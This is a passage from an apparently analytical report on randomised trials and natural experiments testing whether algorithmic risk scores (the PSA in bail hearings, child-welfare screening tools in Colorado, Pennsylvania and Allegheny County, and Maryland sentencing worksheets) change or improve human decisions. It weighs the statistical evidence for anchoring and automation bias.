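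The judge had other information in every case. A police officer's sworn statement described the arrest, and the lawyers sometimes added details about the defendant's job, family or criminal history. The judge then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court.

The court assigned cases this way from mid-2017 until the end of 2019. Imai and colleagues analysed the first year of cases, which involved 1,891 people, and followed each person for 12 months.

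Imai and colleagues concluded that the PSA printout had little overall effect on the judge or on defendants. When the judge did not have the printout, 74.8 per cent of defendants received signature bonds, 29.3 per cent missed court and 28.0 per cent committed a new offence. When the judge had it, the figures were 74.4, 29.7 and 27.3 per cent.

However, the average conceals a change. Court staff calculated the PSA's recommendation in every case, even when the judge never saw it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, could therefore compare the judge's decisions with the recommendation in both groups:

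| What the PSA recommended | Share given cash bail without the printout | Share given cash bail with the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 14.9% (89 of 599) | 11.4% (70 of 613) |
| Cash bail | 43.3% (149 of 344) | 51.6% (173 of 335) |

With the printout, the judge was more lenient when the PSA recommended a signature bond and stricter when it recommended cash bail. These shifts cancelled out in the average, much as they did in Virginia's sentencing figures. The judge's decisions agreed with the PSA in 69.9 per cent of cases without the printout and 75.5 per cent with it. The increase of 5.6 points has a standard error of 2.0, so it is unlikely to be chance. As with the override counts from other courts, the 75.5 per cent alone would have greatly overstated the PSA's influence, because the judge agreed with it in most cases even without the printout.

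The trial does not show which part of the printout mattered, because the judge received the scores, the recommendation and a summary of the defendant's record together. Albright's work in Kentucky suggests that a recommendation can change decisions by itself. The shift also need not be anchoring, because the printout contained real information about the defendant.

Imai and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that the effect differed by gender. Signature bonds rose from 79 to 84 per cent for women and fell from 74 to 72 per cent for men, even though the PSA does not use gender. Only 400 of the defendants were women, so these figures are less certain than the overall ones. The printout had little effect on racial differences.

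### Whether the judge became more accurate

Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of mistake. The first, a signature bond for someone who then committed a new offence, is the only kind that can be identified from court records. The second is cash bail for someone who would not have committed a new offence if given a signature bond.

Random assignment gets around this. The share of defendants who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond should be the same in both groups. The judge either gives each of these people a signature bond or gives them unnecessary cash bail. If the printout leads the judge to give signature bonds to one more of them in every hundred, unnecessary cash bail must fall by one in every hundred. So:

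change in mistakes = change in signature bonds followed by an offence − change in signature bonds not followed by an offence

In the raw counts, signature bonds followed by an offence fell from 22.4 to 21.3 per cent of all cases, and bonds not followed by one rose from 52.4 to 53.1 per cent. Mistakes therefore fell by just under 2 percentage points. A difference this small could easily be chance. In the 2025 version of the paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues report that the PSA did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. They also found no clear sign that it improved the judge's choice of which recommendations to override.

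They describe their estimates as relatively precise, but the trial could still have missed a real benefit. The margin of error on the raw figure is about 7 points in either direction, although their adjustment for the details of each case should narrow it. The printout raised agreement by only 5.6 points, so even if every extra agreement had corrected a mistake, the improvement would have been hard to detect.

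The researchers also asked how the PSA would have done without the judge. It recommended cash bail for 36 per cent of defendants, and the judge set it for 25 per cent. The records show whether people released against the PSA's advice went on to offend, but not what defendants given cash bail would have done on the signature bond that the PSA recommended. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the best and worst results that the PSA could have had. Even in the best case, it would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did. The number of releases followed by an offence was not clearly different.

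Whether the judge alone or the PSA alone makes better decisions depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The judge alone was clearly better if one unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one release that leads to a new offence. Many people would give more weight to the new offence, and for them the data don't settle the question. The researchers tried ratios from a hundredth to a hundred, and the PSA alone was not clearly better at any of them. They ran the same test on Llama 3, an open-source language model that is now several generations old, and found that it too would have set much more unnecessary cash bail than the judge.

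This scoring counts cash bail as the right decision for anyone who would offend on a signature bond. But in Dane County, 23 per cent of defendants given cash bail still committed a new offence within the follow-up period.

The trial's main weakness is that it tested only one judge, as Grimon and Mills point out. Kentucky's judges varied widely in how often they followed recommendations, so another judge might have reacted differently. The data are also interim and cover about 40 per cent of the cases in the trial. The same judge decided both groups of cases. If the judge learned something about risk in general from the printouts, that knowledge would have carried over to the cases without printouts and made the effect look smaller.

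### Teams and days in Douglas County

The first of the child-welfare trials took place in Douglas County, Colorado. The county introduced its tool in February 2019 as a year-long randomised trial, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. The centre is Vaithianathan's research group, but Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman evaluated the tool independently. Their abstract in the American Economic Association's conference programme, *Decision-Making in Child Protective Services* (2024), lists the outcomes they studied: decisions to investigate, the time those decisions took, later reports, and placements in foster care.

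The teams that had the tool on each day were chosen at random. Those teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for each report.

The clearest result, reported in a review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), is that the tool shortened the handling of each report by about 5 per cent. The review also reports that staff relied on the tool less when they had better information from elsewhere. Grimon and Mills also describe some change in investigation rates. The county had decided before the trial to show teams the score only after they had reached their own decision. If teams kept to that order, the trial measured whether a score changes decisions people have already made, and it may influence those less than decisions made after seeing the score.

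The trial had too little statistical power to show whether children were better off, so it would probably have missed an effect even if there was one. Grimon and Mills attribute the low power to disruption from the pandemic and the way the trial assigned cases.

One drawback of assigning whole meetings is that a strict or hurried team will treat all of its cases that day in a similar way. Twenty cases from one meeting therefore give researchers less information than twenty cases from twenty meetings.

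The other drawback is that most reports concern families who are reported more than once. Each new report went to a new meeting, which might or might not have the tool. If half of all meetings had it, a family with three reports would have a seven in eight chance of at least one meeting with the tool. Most of the families who started without a score would eventually get one, so comparing the two groups' outcomes a year later would show little difference even if the score had a large effect.

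Recordings of Douglas County's meetings reveal more than the trial does about how teams used the score.

### Families in Larimer County

Grimon and Mills avoided this problem in Larimer County by randomly assigning families instead of meetings. They assigned each family to a group the first time it came up during the trial and kept it there for any later reports. Households often split up and re-form, so they assigned mothers and tracked their children. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children, named on 2,832 reports.

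Teams looked up every family in the tool. The screen showed each child's score for families in one group, with the highest score most prominent, and showed no score for the rest, for whom the note-taker wrote "No Score". Staff knew about the trial. They did not have to use the tool, but they mentioned the score in their notes for at least 73 per cent of the decisions where it was available. About 170 workers took part, so the results depend much less on one person's habits than Dane County's do.

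Showing teams the score did not change the share of families they investigated, which was about 30 per cent, or lead them to investigate more high-scoring children. In both groups, teams investigated children with high scores about as often as children with low ones.

The children's health nevertheless seems to have improved. Grimon and Mills linked the county's files to statewide hospital records and counted six kinds of visit that doctors and researchers associate with abuse or neglect. They excluded visits in the first 30 days because an investigation could itself lead to a visit.

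| Type of hospital visit | Average per child without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admission | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |

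The p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the one observed if the score had no effect. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05, and none of the six results meets that threshold. But all six differences are in the same direction, and Grimon and Mills combined them into one index of harm, weighting each equally. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams could see a score, with a p-value of 0.046. For comparison, the index was 0.46 standard deviations higher for children who went into foster care during the trial than for other children.

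The difference was largest among the children who suffered most. Without the score, 1.5 per cent of children had an index in the worst 1 per cent of the whole sample, compared with about 0.6 per cent with the score.

### Better outcomes without more investigations

A score could protect children even though teams did not investigate more of those with high scores, because teams could still choose different high-scoring children to investigate.

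Suppose 100 children all score 18 and a team can investigate 30 of them. Ten of the 100 will come to serious harm unless someone visits. A team that chooses at random will reach three of those ten on average, and a team that chooses a little better might reach five. If a visit always prevents the harm, seven children are harmed in the first case and five in the second, although both teams investigated 30 per cent of the children who scored 18.

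Grimon and Mills tested this on children whose reports the teams had closed. Investigators did not visit these children after that report, so any difference in harm between teams that could see a score and teams that could not should come from which reports they chose to close. The children's harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team could see a score, though this difference was only marginally significant. The score apparently helped teams recognise which children would be safe without a visit.

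Other evidence supports the same explanation. Investigators, who did not see the score, found injuries on 6 per cent of the children they visited when the team had no score and on about 11 per cent when it had one. Among children who scored 16 to 20, those whom teams without the score chose to investigate were less likely to have been in hospital recently than those whose reports the teams closed. That difference disappeared when teams had the score. The teams couldn't see medical records, so they must have recognised the danger in some other way.

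The score may have helped by saving the teams effort. It summarised the family's history, which staff could otherwise look up piece by piece, and left out the current allegation, which only the team knew. A team that spends less time on old records has more time to consider how the current call differs. In the meeting notes, words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", became 6.5 per cent more common, and references to siblings and custody rose by 7 per cent. These changes are small, and the researchers chose the word lists themselves, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

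Almost all of the reduction in harm came from difficult cases, meaning those where the notes expressed uncertainty, the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes, or the child had been in hospital in the previous six months. A team would gain little from extra time on a case that was already clear.

High-scoring families also don't always need another investigation. Many high-scoring children already had an open case, and within the past year investigators had visited 30 per cent of those with the highest score.

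Grimon and Mills cannot rule out a simpler explanation, that seeing any score reminded teams to think about the family's history. A team might then have reacted to a 9 in much the same way as to a 14. Opening the tool could not have been the reminder, since teams did that for both groups.

The size of the effect is harder to explain than its direction. Only 30 per cent of children received an investigation. If better-chosen investigations account for the whole reduction of 0.05 standard deviations across all children, they must have prevented, on average, about 0.17 standard deviations more harm than investigations in the group without scores. That is more than a third of the difference between children who went into foster care and those who didn't. This is believable only if a few visits prevented a great deal of harm. The fall in the number of the most extreme cases fits this explanation,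 but it also means that the result depends on a small number of children. Grimon and Mills estimate that the groups differed by about 20 such cases.

The results for Black children are less certain. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the score investigated Black children about 60 percentage points more often than others, while teams with the score investigated the two groups at similar rates. But the sample included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23. The score also seemed to reduce differences in harm by race, ethnicity, gender and income, but none of these reductions was statistically significant.

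### The algorithm without the team

If the score predicts harm, teams might have done better by simply following it. The law did not allow Larimer County to test this on real families, so Grimon and Mills simulated it, using the children whose teams had no score. They imagined a rule that investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores and worked out what would have happened to each child:

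| Team's real decision | Algorithm's decision | What the simulation assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Investigate | The child's real outcome |
| Close | Close | The child's real outcome |
| Investigate | Close | The child does no worse without the visit |
| Close | Investigate | The visit reduces harm by a chosen amount |

The third assumption favours the algorithm, since some of those visits probably helped. The fourth is a guess, so Grimon and Mills tried a range of values. Teams with the score did better than the algorithm alone unless a visit prevented an implausibly large amount of harm, but the difference was not statistically significant. Because the assumptions favour the algorithm, the real difference may be larger. The paper's claim that people and the algorithm together would outperform automation is reasonable, but the simulation doesn't prove it.

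A less drastic change would be to keep the team but require an investigation for the highest scores, as Allegheny County does by default. Such a rule would help high-scoring children whose reports the team would otherwise close. Among children who scored 20 and whose reports were closed, the later harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams worked without the score, but only 0.1 above when they could see it. So a compulsory investigation might have protected many children when teams worked without the score, but would have added much less once they could see it. The estimate is rough because few children scored 20, and the reduction in the index has a p-value of 0.070.

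Relying on an algorithm alone would also have meant investigating Hispanic and low-income children more often than the teams did, with no sign that this would have protected them better.

### How far to trust the Larimer result

The p-value of 0.046 is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and it comes from an index the researchers chose later. Before the trial, they had specified the six kinds of hospital visit but not how to combine them. The index is a standard one, and most of the alternatives they tried gave similar results. The exception was a simple count of hospital visits in any of the six categories, which fell by 13 per cent with a p-value of 0.100. The researchers also had not planned the analysis of the worst hundredth in advance.

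The 21 per cent fall in injuries is uncertain too. Its standard error implies a range from a fall of about 43 per cent to a rise of about 2 per cent.

The findings have also changed between drafts. In the American Economic Association programme from January 2024, Grimon and Mills reported that injuries fell by 32 per cent and that teams with the score investigated fewer high-risk children and more low-risk ones. The second finding disappeared when they removed 544 children whose cases went to overflow meetings, where nobody used the tool. Removing them makes sense as long as a family's chance of going to an overflow meeting did not depend on its group. Because of a software error, earlier drafts also described the reductions in disparities as highly significant.

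Other checks are more reassuring. The tool was temporarily unavailable for 11 per cent of the children whose teams should have seen a score, and these children's outcomes resembled those of children whose teams were not meant to see one. Low-priority hospital visits did not change, so families had not simply become less willing to take children to hospital. The results also hold when the researchers adjust for the children's earlier hospital visits.

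The county's own records don't confirm the improvement. New reports fell by 5 per cent, which could easily be chance, and the trial was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals. Grimon and Mills argue that new reports are a poor measure of harm because they depend on who is watching the child. Reports from the police fell by 12.5 per cent and reports from schools rose by 7.6 per cent, but neither change was statistically significant.

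Finally, the trial was not fully independent of the tool's developers. Vaithianathan's group did the random assignment and supplied the scores, and the study is part of a research programme that she leads with Putnam-Hornstein. Overall, it is more likely than not that the score helped children in Larimer County, but a second trial could easily show a much smaller benefit.

### Supervisors in Northampton County

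*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a 14-month trial of a risk score in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, covering 4,752 referrals of children. Supervisors, who decide which cases need closer scrutiny, received the score along with the usual case records.

Giving supervisors access to the score led to more foster-care placements and more services for the children at highest predicted risk, and made little difference for children at lower risk. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that it widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes.

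The fall in later reports suggests that the extra help went to families who needed it. Unlike Larimer's hospital records, though, reports can also fall because children in foster care no longer live with the parents whom a neighbour or teacher might have reported. If the score causes more placements, it will prevent some reports whether or not the placements were necessary. Services could instead increase reports, because they bring more professionals into a family's home, and professionals must report suspected abuse. In that case the true benefit would be larger than the fall in reports.

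More placements are also not a benefit in themselves. Removing a child from a family is a drastic step, and a fall in reports does not show that each extra removal was justified. If supervisors placed some children because of a high score, the trial cannot show whether they gave the score too much weight or responded sensibly to good information about a child's risk.

### Following the score and using it in other ways

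Larimer's teams did not investigate more children with high scores, while Northampton's supervisors did more for those children, yet both trials found signs that the score helped. Dane County's judge moved toward the PSA's recommendations without becoming detectably more accurate. How closely officials follow a score therefore does not reliably show whether it is useful.

The two counties' results most likely differ because they used the score for different decisions. Larimer's teams decided whether a new allegation called for an investigation. The allegation often settles that question, and the Larimer score did not take it into account. Northampton's supervisors decided how much attention and help a case needed. A family's long-term risk bears more directly on that decision, so it makes sense to give the score more weight there.

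The counties may also have differed in how much they could do in response to the scores. Larimer's teams investigated about 30 per cent of children with or without the score, and Grimon and Mills suggest that money, time and the law kept them near that level. To investigate one more high-scoring child, they probably had to leave out another. Northampton increased services for children at the highest risk without cutting them much for others, so its supervisors may not have faced the same trade-off.

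Training could also have mattered. Before the trial, Larimer's staff worked through examples in which the right decision went against the score, and at the end of the trial their supervisors could still explain correctly that the score summarised only a family's history. The teams also had to agree unanimously, so a worker impressed by a score of 19 had to persuade about four colleagues, whereas a supervisor deciding alone wouldn't have to persuade anyone.

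These explanations are hard to separate because the two counties differ in all of these ways. A county could test the first, the type of decision, by showing the same score to randomly chosen hotline screeners and investigation supervisors. If the supervisors followed the score and the screeners didn't, the type of decision would be the best explanation.

Larimer's result is also the best evidence so far that officials can see a score without their decisions moving toward it. Teams looked up the score, read it aloud and wrote it down, but investigated high-scoring children no more often than teams without it. That is hard to reconcile with strong anchoring on the score, at least when trained people make a yes-or-no decision as a group. It doesn't rule out weaker anchoring, or anchoring in team members' private estimates of a child's risk, which the trial did not record.

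## When the score was wrong: the Allegheny County glitch

The randomised trials used working scores, which officials had good reason to follow. Wrong scores are a better test of anchoring, but no agency would deliberately show them to people deciding whether a child is in danger. Allegheny County accidentally showed wrong scores with the first version of its tool.

### What went wrong

When a screener entered a report, the tool searched the county's databases for facts about each person named in it, such as earlier reports or time in jail. De-Arteaga and colleagues explain that some of these live searches returned zero when the correct number was higher. The tool could therefore treat a mother with four earlier neglect reports as if she had none, and the screener would probably see a score that was too low.

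Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) suggests a cause. Programmers had set some variables to search the finalised data tables, but information about a new report is first stored in temporary tables. Before the launch, researchers had checked the software by scoring people from historical records. Those records were already complete, so the check probably couldn't have exposed a fault that affected only new ones.

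De-Arteaga and colleagues call the number on the screen the *shown score* and the number the model should have produced the *assessed score*. They worked out the assessed score later by recalculating the model's inputs. A *corrective override* is an override made when the shown score was wrong.

The two scores could also differ because the details of a case changed. For example, staff might first record one adult as the suspected abuser and later name another. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered less than the false zeros.

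In a 2022 reanalysis, De-Arteaga and the same two colleagues counted the errors. Of 10,946 reports between August 2016 and December 2017, only 2,458, or 22 per cent, had a shown score that matched the assessed score. The shown score was too low in 53 per cent and too high in 24 per cent. A false zero could raise a score because some records lower it. For 45 per cent of families, for example, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score. Many of the errors were small, and only 10 per cent of cases were off by more than 5 points.

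A one-point error could remove the mandatory flag, because a report lost the flag if its highest placement score dropped from 18 to 17.

| | Flag shown | Flag not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Report should have had the flag | 891 | 1,958 |
| Report should not have had the flag | 41 | 8,056 |

The tool therefore failed to flag 69 per cent of the reports that qualified. In 223 of the missed reports, the screen showed the correct score but not the flag. This could happen when the placement score was wrongly below 18 but the score shown came from the re-referral model.

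De-Arteaga and colleagues studied the fault only up to December 2017, but it lasted longer. *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WHYY, reports that the county confirmed that for more than two years, workers sometimes saw wrong scores. The county used the first version for only about 27 months, so the evaluations of that version describe a partly broken tool. The county acknowledges that technical problems may have weakened the evaluation's results and made them fade sooner.

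### Decisions that followed the right score

For their first analysis, in 2020, De-Arteaga and colleagues excluded reports that staff had no discretion over and reports without a score, which left 11,802 reports. If screeners had relied only on the score they were shown, they would have treated reports with the same shown score alike, whether or not that score was right.

Staff did not rely on the shown score alone. Among reports with a shown score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low and around 30 per cent of the others. The investigations mostly supported these choices. The county accepted for services more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated families.

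Staff also seemed more willing to reject a mandatory flag when it was wrong. They screened in 66 per cent of all flagged reports but only 57 per cent of those flagged in error.

Among reports that qualified for the flag, staff screened in roughly the same share whatever score they saw. Even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low, they were as likely to investigate as when they saw a flag.

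### What would count as anchoring

Results like these can look like evidence against anchoring when they are not. The following figures are invented to show why:

| Assessed score | Shown score | Share screened in (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 35% |
| 18 | 12 | 65% |
| 18 | 18 | 77% |

In the first two rows, screeners saw a score of 12 for every family, but they investigated far more of the families who should have scored 18. They must have learned about the danger from something else, and they appear to have corrected for the error in the score.

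When screeners saw the correct score of 18, they investigated 77 per cent of such families. Seeing a false score of 12 instead lowered the rate by 12 percentage points. If screeners had treated these families exactly like families whose correct score was 12, the rate would have fallen by 42 points, to 35 per cent. The wrong score therefore had 29 per cent (12 ÷ 42) of the effect it would have had if screeners had believed it completely.

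Researchers can test whether screeners have information beyond the shown score by comparing cases with the same shown score but different assessed scores. Testing whether a wrong score pulls decisions toward it requires comparing cases with the same assessed score but different shown scores. Screeners can have that extra information and still be clearly influenced by wrong scores.

The comparison of reports with shown scores between 11 and 15 is good evidence that Allegheny's screeners used other information. But because it holds the shown score roughly fixed, it can't show whether a low score made them less likely to screen a report in. The gap between 66 and 57 per cent has the same limitation, since every report in that comparison had a flag. To test the effect of the wrong flags, a study would compare wrongly flagged reports with unflagged reports that had the same assessed scores.

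The comparison among reports that qualified for the flag does hold the assessed risk roughly fixed. Staff screened in about 77 per cent of reports like those in the second row of the invented table, and about the same share of those like the third. Taken at face value, that is strong evidence against anchoring on the low number.

### The 2022 reanalysis

In their reanalysis, De-Arteaga and colleagues applied the same kind of test to all 23,626 reports at once, 12,680 of which came from before the tool was introduced. Staff screened in 63 per cent of these reports before the tool and 57 per cent afterwards. In the 2020 analysis, the rate was about 45 per cent in both periods, so the percentages in the two papers are not comparable.

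The researchers used a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed. In outline:

tendency to screen in = effect of the assessed score and assessed flag + effect of each kind of display error + effects of the month, the screener and the allegations

They repeated the analysis on the reports that staff had screened in, to see how often the investigation led the county to offer services or reopen a closed case. If staff investigated a group of families only because of a wrong score, few of those investigations should have led to either outcome.

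The main version of the regression gives its results as log-odds. A simpler linear version gives percentage points and mostly agrees:

| Display error | Change in share screened in | Change in share of investigations leading to services or a reopened case |
|---|---|---|
| Number too low | +9.3 points | +17.3 points |
| Number too high | +2.4 points | +4.8 points |
| Flag wrongly missing | −4.5 points | +5.0 points |
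| Flag wrongly shown | +13.3 points | −19.1 points |

The effects add up when a report had more than one error. For instance, a flag usually went missing because the score was too low, so the typical report without its flag had a combined change of +4.8 points.

Staff investigated more, although anchoring on a low number should have made them investigate less. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that staff avoided errors of omission, meaning they did not close dangerous reports just because the tool gave no warning. The second column supports this conclusion, because the extra investigations led to services or a reopened case unusually often.

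The missing flag deserves more attention than they give it. They add its effect to that of the low number, get a positive total, and conclude that the missing flags did no harm. But the −4.5 points for the flag alone comes from comparing reports that kept the flag with reports that lost it, among those with the same assessed score and the same kind of error in the number. Staff investigated slightly fewer of the reports that had lost the flag, and the second column gives no sign that these families were safer. Larger errors were more likely to remove a flag, so a lower number may also have contributed to the difference.

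When the score was too high, staff investigated slightly more often, as anchoring predicts. The effect was clearest among reports with low assessed scores and close to zero among reports with high assessed scores. However, these investigations were no less likely than others to lead to services or a reopened case, so the families may have needed them.

The flag itself can't explain most of the rise in screen-ins among reports that qualified for it. In the same study, staff screened in 65 per cent of these reports before the tool and 77 per cent afterwards, while the share for all other reports fell from 61 to 49 per cent. But more than two-thirds of the qualifying reports never displayed the flag, and in the unadjusted figures staff screened in about the same share with and without it.

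De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the scores staff saw on most of these reports were still fairly high, which may have been warning enough. They also suggest that the tool's arrival made staff pay more attention to family history in general, much as Green and Chen's online participants gave risk more weight after seeing scores. In that case, the tool could have changed decisions even when its score was wrong.

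### Why the errors were not random

The 9.3-point increase for reports with understated scores can't be an effect of the scores themselves, since no screener would worry more about a family because its score was low. Those reports must have differed from correctly scored ones in ways the regression didn't capture. Differences big enough to turn an expected fall into a rise could also hide some anchoring.

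False zeros could erase much of the record of a family with a long history in the county's databases, but they had no effect on a family with no history there. De-Arteaga and colleagues checked whether the errors depended on the case by trying to predict their size from the other available data. The predictions were moderately accurate and much better than guessing. They couldn't go further because neither they nor the county has been able to reproduce the fault.

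Another invented example shows how this could hide anchoring. Suppose staff screen in 77 per cent of reports with an assessed score of 18, whether they see 18 or 12, so the displayed score appears to have no effect. But suppose the reports with a false 12 involved more alarming calls, and staff would have screened in 90 per cent of them if they had seen the right score. The false score would then have lowered the share investigated by 13 percentage points, but the more alarming calls would have hidden the drop.

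The county's records suggest that the understated reports were more serious than others with the same assessed score, since their investigations led to services or a reopened case much more often. De-Arteaga and colleagues treat this as a sign of good judgement by the screeners, and it may well be. It also suggests that the two groups of reports were not directly comparable. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers measured outcomes, because a county can reopen a closed case only for a family that already has one, and those are the families whose records could be lost.

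The recalculated scores may also reflect information that staff learned only by investigating. If an investigation revealed that a different adult was responsible, and the county updated the file, the recalculated score could rise because staff had screened the report in. The original score would then look too low, and the decision to investigate would look like a correction, even though the screener had seen the best score available at the time. De-Arteaga and colleagues expect such changes to have had little effect on scores, but nobody knows how many of the mismatches they caused.

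The effects on screening went in the same directions in several other checks. The researchers tried different statistical models and repeated the analysis on only the 3,850 reports from the three months before the tool was introduced and the three months after the county fixed a separate problem that had given newborns a score of 0. These checks can rule out some modelling mistakes, but the errors in the scores were still not random.

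It is very unlikely that Allegheny's screeners followed the score without thinking, because their decisions varied so much among reports with the same displayed score. A low score may have had a modest influence on them, but this remains uncertain.

### Flags that should not have been there

The reanalysis also found a hint of errors of commission, in which staff investigate because of the tool when the evidence doesn't warrant it. A wrong flag usually came with a score that was too high, and the two errors together raised the share screened in by almost 16 percentage points in the linear version. The resulting investigations led to services or a reopened case about 14 percentage points less often than comparable ones. Staff may therefore have visited some families only because of the flag.

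This result comes from just 41 reports, and outcomes are available only for those that staff screened in. In the main regression, the combined effect on screening had a p-value of 0.02. De-Arteaga and colleagues had set a significance threshold of 0.01, stricter than many researchers use, and describe the finding only as a tendency toward automation bias.

This result can be consistent with the 2020 finding that staff rejected wrong flags more often than others. Staff could screen in fewer wrongly flagged reports than correctly flagged ones, because they could see that the families were at lower risk, but still screen in more of them than they would have without the flag. The 2020 finding is also uncertain. If that sample contained a similar number of wrong flags, the figure of 57 per cent has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, a range that includes 66 per cent.

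Even if the effect is real, it may not be anchoring. Some screeners may have sent out an investigator to avoid asking for a supervisor's approval, and overstating the score without adding a flag had a much smaller effect, 2.4 points. Missing flags also changed the procedure, by making it easier to close a report. In both cases, the procedure attached to the score is at least as likely an explanation as the score itself.

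### How screeners could have corrected the errors

The false zeros affected the tool's search but not the records that staff could read. Screeners had long used a program called Client View to look people up across the county's services. Before the tool arrived, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services required them to review all the relevant information and pass it to a supervisor. A report typically took 30 to 60 minutes to process, which left time to read a file. Screeners also knew what the caller had said, which the first version of the tool did not use.

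Many screeners had probably read the records before they saw the score. In a survey for the county, more than 60 per cent of screeners said they rarely or never searched the records again after seeing a high score. Some said they had already searched them. Others thought another search was unnecessary because the score used the same data. That assumption was risky while the tool was losing some of those data.

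Staff shortages may have given the score even less influence on decisions. In late 2017, when calls were piling up, screeners began sorting them by apparent seriousness before running the tool, so the score could not affect their initial judgment. Some reports they had judged not serious turned out, a week or two later, to have high scores.

Experience may also have helped. Many of the screeners had learned the job without a score and knew how to interpret the raw records. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool was introduced would do as well. Cheng and Chouldechova found that newer screeners' decisions followed the score more closely, which is a reason for concern, but they did not test how those screeners handled wrong scores.

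The tool gave no reasons for its scores, and it is unclear whether reasons would have helped. If the tool had listed "earlier reports: 0" for a family that a screener knew well, she might have spotted the error immediately. But she might also have trusted the list and not opened the file, which would have made the false zero more dangerous.

Some screeners noticed that something was wrong. Nearly three-quarters of those surveyed said they occasionally saw scores that seemed inaccurate, and another 11 per cent said this happened frequently. They told a supervisor, checked the available data or contacted technical staff. The county later added a way to report surprising scores through the tool. However, the survey was small, and a correct score can seem inaccurate to a screener.

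A screener could also correct an error without noticing it. Suppose the screen shows a score of 8 instead of 18. One screener reads the file, realises that the 8 must be wrong and sends an investigator. Another sends an investigator based on the file alone, ignoring the score. The county's records would show the same corrective override in both cases, although only the first screener would have made good use of a correct score.

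Screeners can probably correct a score that is too low more easily than one that is too high. A screener who finds three earlier reports in the file has a concrete reason to distrust a low score. She has to be confident that she hasn't missed anything to distrust a high one, and a mistake could leave a child in danger. This could explain why the evidence that screeners avoid errors of omission is so much stronger than the evidence that they avoid errors of commission.

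### Race and neighbourhood poverty

Correcting the scores could still be unfair if staff gave some families the benefit of the doubt more often than others. In the 2020 analysis, staff screened in slightly fewer Black children and slightly more white children after the county introduced the tool. Among reports that qualified for the flag, the screen-in rate rose for both groups, slightly more for white children.

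The reanalysis found little change in the gap. It also compared staff's decisions with what would have happened if the county had investigated the highest shown scores until it reached the same total:

| | Staff before the tool | Staff with the tool | Shown score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports with a Black child | 68% | 62% | 66% |
| Other reports | 59% | 53% | 51% |
| Poorer neighbourhoods | 66% | 58% | 65% |
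| Other neighbourhoods | 61% | 57% | 54% |

A neighbourhood counted as poorer if at least a fifth of its households were below the poverty level. The racial gap stayed at 9 points, while the gap between neighbourhoods fell from 5 points to 1. After adjusting for the features of the reports, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant evidence that the tool had changed either gap. Staff were more likely to screen in reports with a Black child at every level of assessed risk, before and after the tool was introduced. However, they responded similarly to differences in risk for both groups.

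Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the racial gap narrowed, but De-Arteaga and colleagues found it unchanged. This may be because De-Arteaga and colleagues' baseline, like that of Stapleton and colleagues, starts only in 2015.

The researchers calculated the last column of the table from the shown scores, so it describes the faulty tool. A working tool might have produced a larger or smaller gap, depending on whose records the searches missed.

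The comparison also doesn't show whether staff corrected wrong scores equally well for Black and white families. De-Arteaga and colleagues included this in their regression but did not report the estimates because there were too few cases. Staff could have responded to correct scores even-handedly and still been more likely to disregard a wrong score for some families than for others.

### Miscalculated sentences in Maryland

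The study of miscalculated sentence recommendations that Albright cites, *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* (Bushway, Owens and Piehl, 2012), is set in Maryland. The state's sentencing guidelines are advisory, and court staff use a worksheet to calculate the recommended sentence.

Maryland's guidelines rank offences and criminal records instead of predicting behaviour, so the recommendation is not a risk score. But the errors in it are still a useful comparison because they seem unrelated to what the judge wanted. Allegheny's false zeros depended on a family's history, which was also a reason to investigate. The Maryland errors were less common for frequent offences and among staff who completed more worksheets, but they come closer than Allegheny's to a random change in the number the judge sees.

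The mistaken recommendations affected sentences for drug and violent offences. For violent offences, judges readily followed recommendations that were too low but discounted those that were too high. Bushway and colleagues did not find this difference for property and drug offences, which are simpler and come before judges more often.

Allegheny's screeners seem to have done the reverse, resisting errors that made a family look safe and perhaps following some that made it look dangerous. Anchoring alone would not explain either pattern, because it should pull decisions toward a wrong score whether that score is too high or too low. The officials' own preferences probably mattered too. A screener who fears missing an abused child has a reason to discount a low score, while a judge who already thinks the guidelines are too harsh may welcome a low recommendation.

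The judges may also have had more trouble recognising a mistake. Allegheny's screeners could look up the records the tool had missed, but a Maryland judge could know every fact of the case and still miss the error unless she worked out the recommendation again herself.

The mistakes affected people's sentences more than the time they served, because parole boards counteracted much of the guidelines' remaining influence. Child-welfare screening has a similar second check only for families who are wrongly flagged. An investigator who visits such a family can close the case, but if staff wrongly close a report, nobody visits the family unless someone calls again.

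## Whether judges' overrides improve on the algorithm

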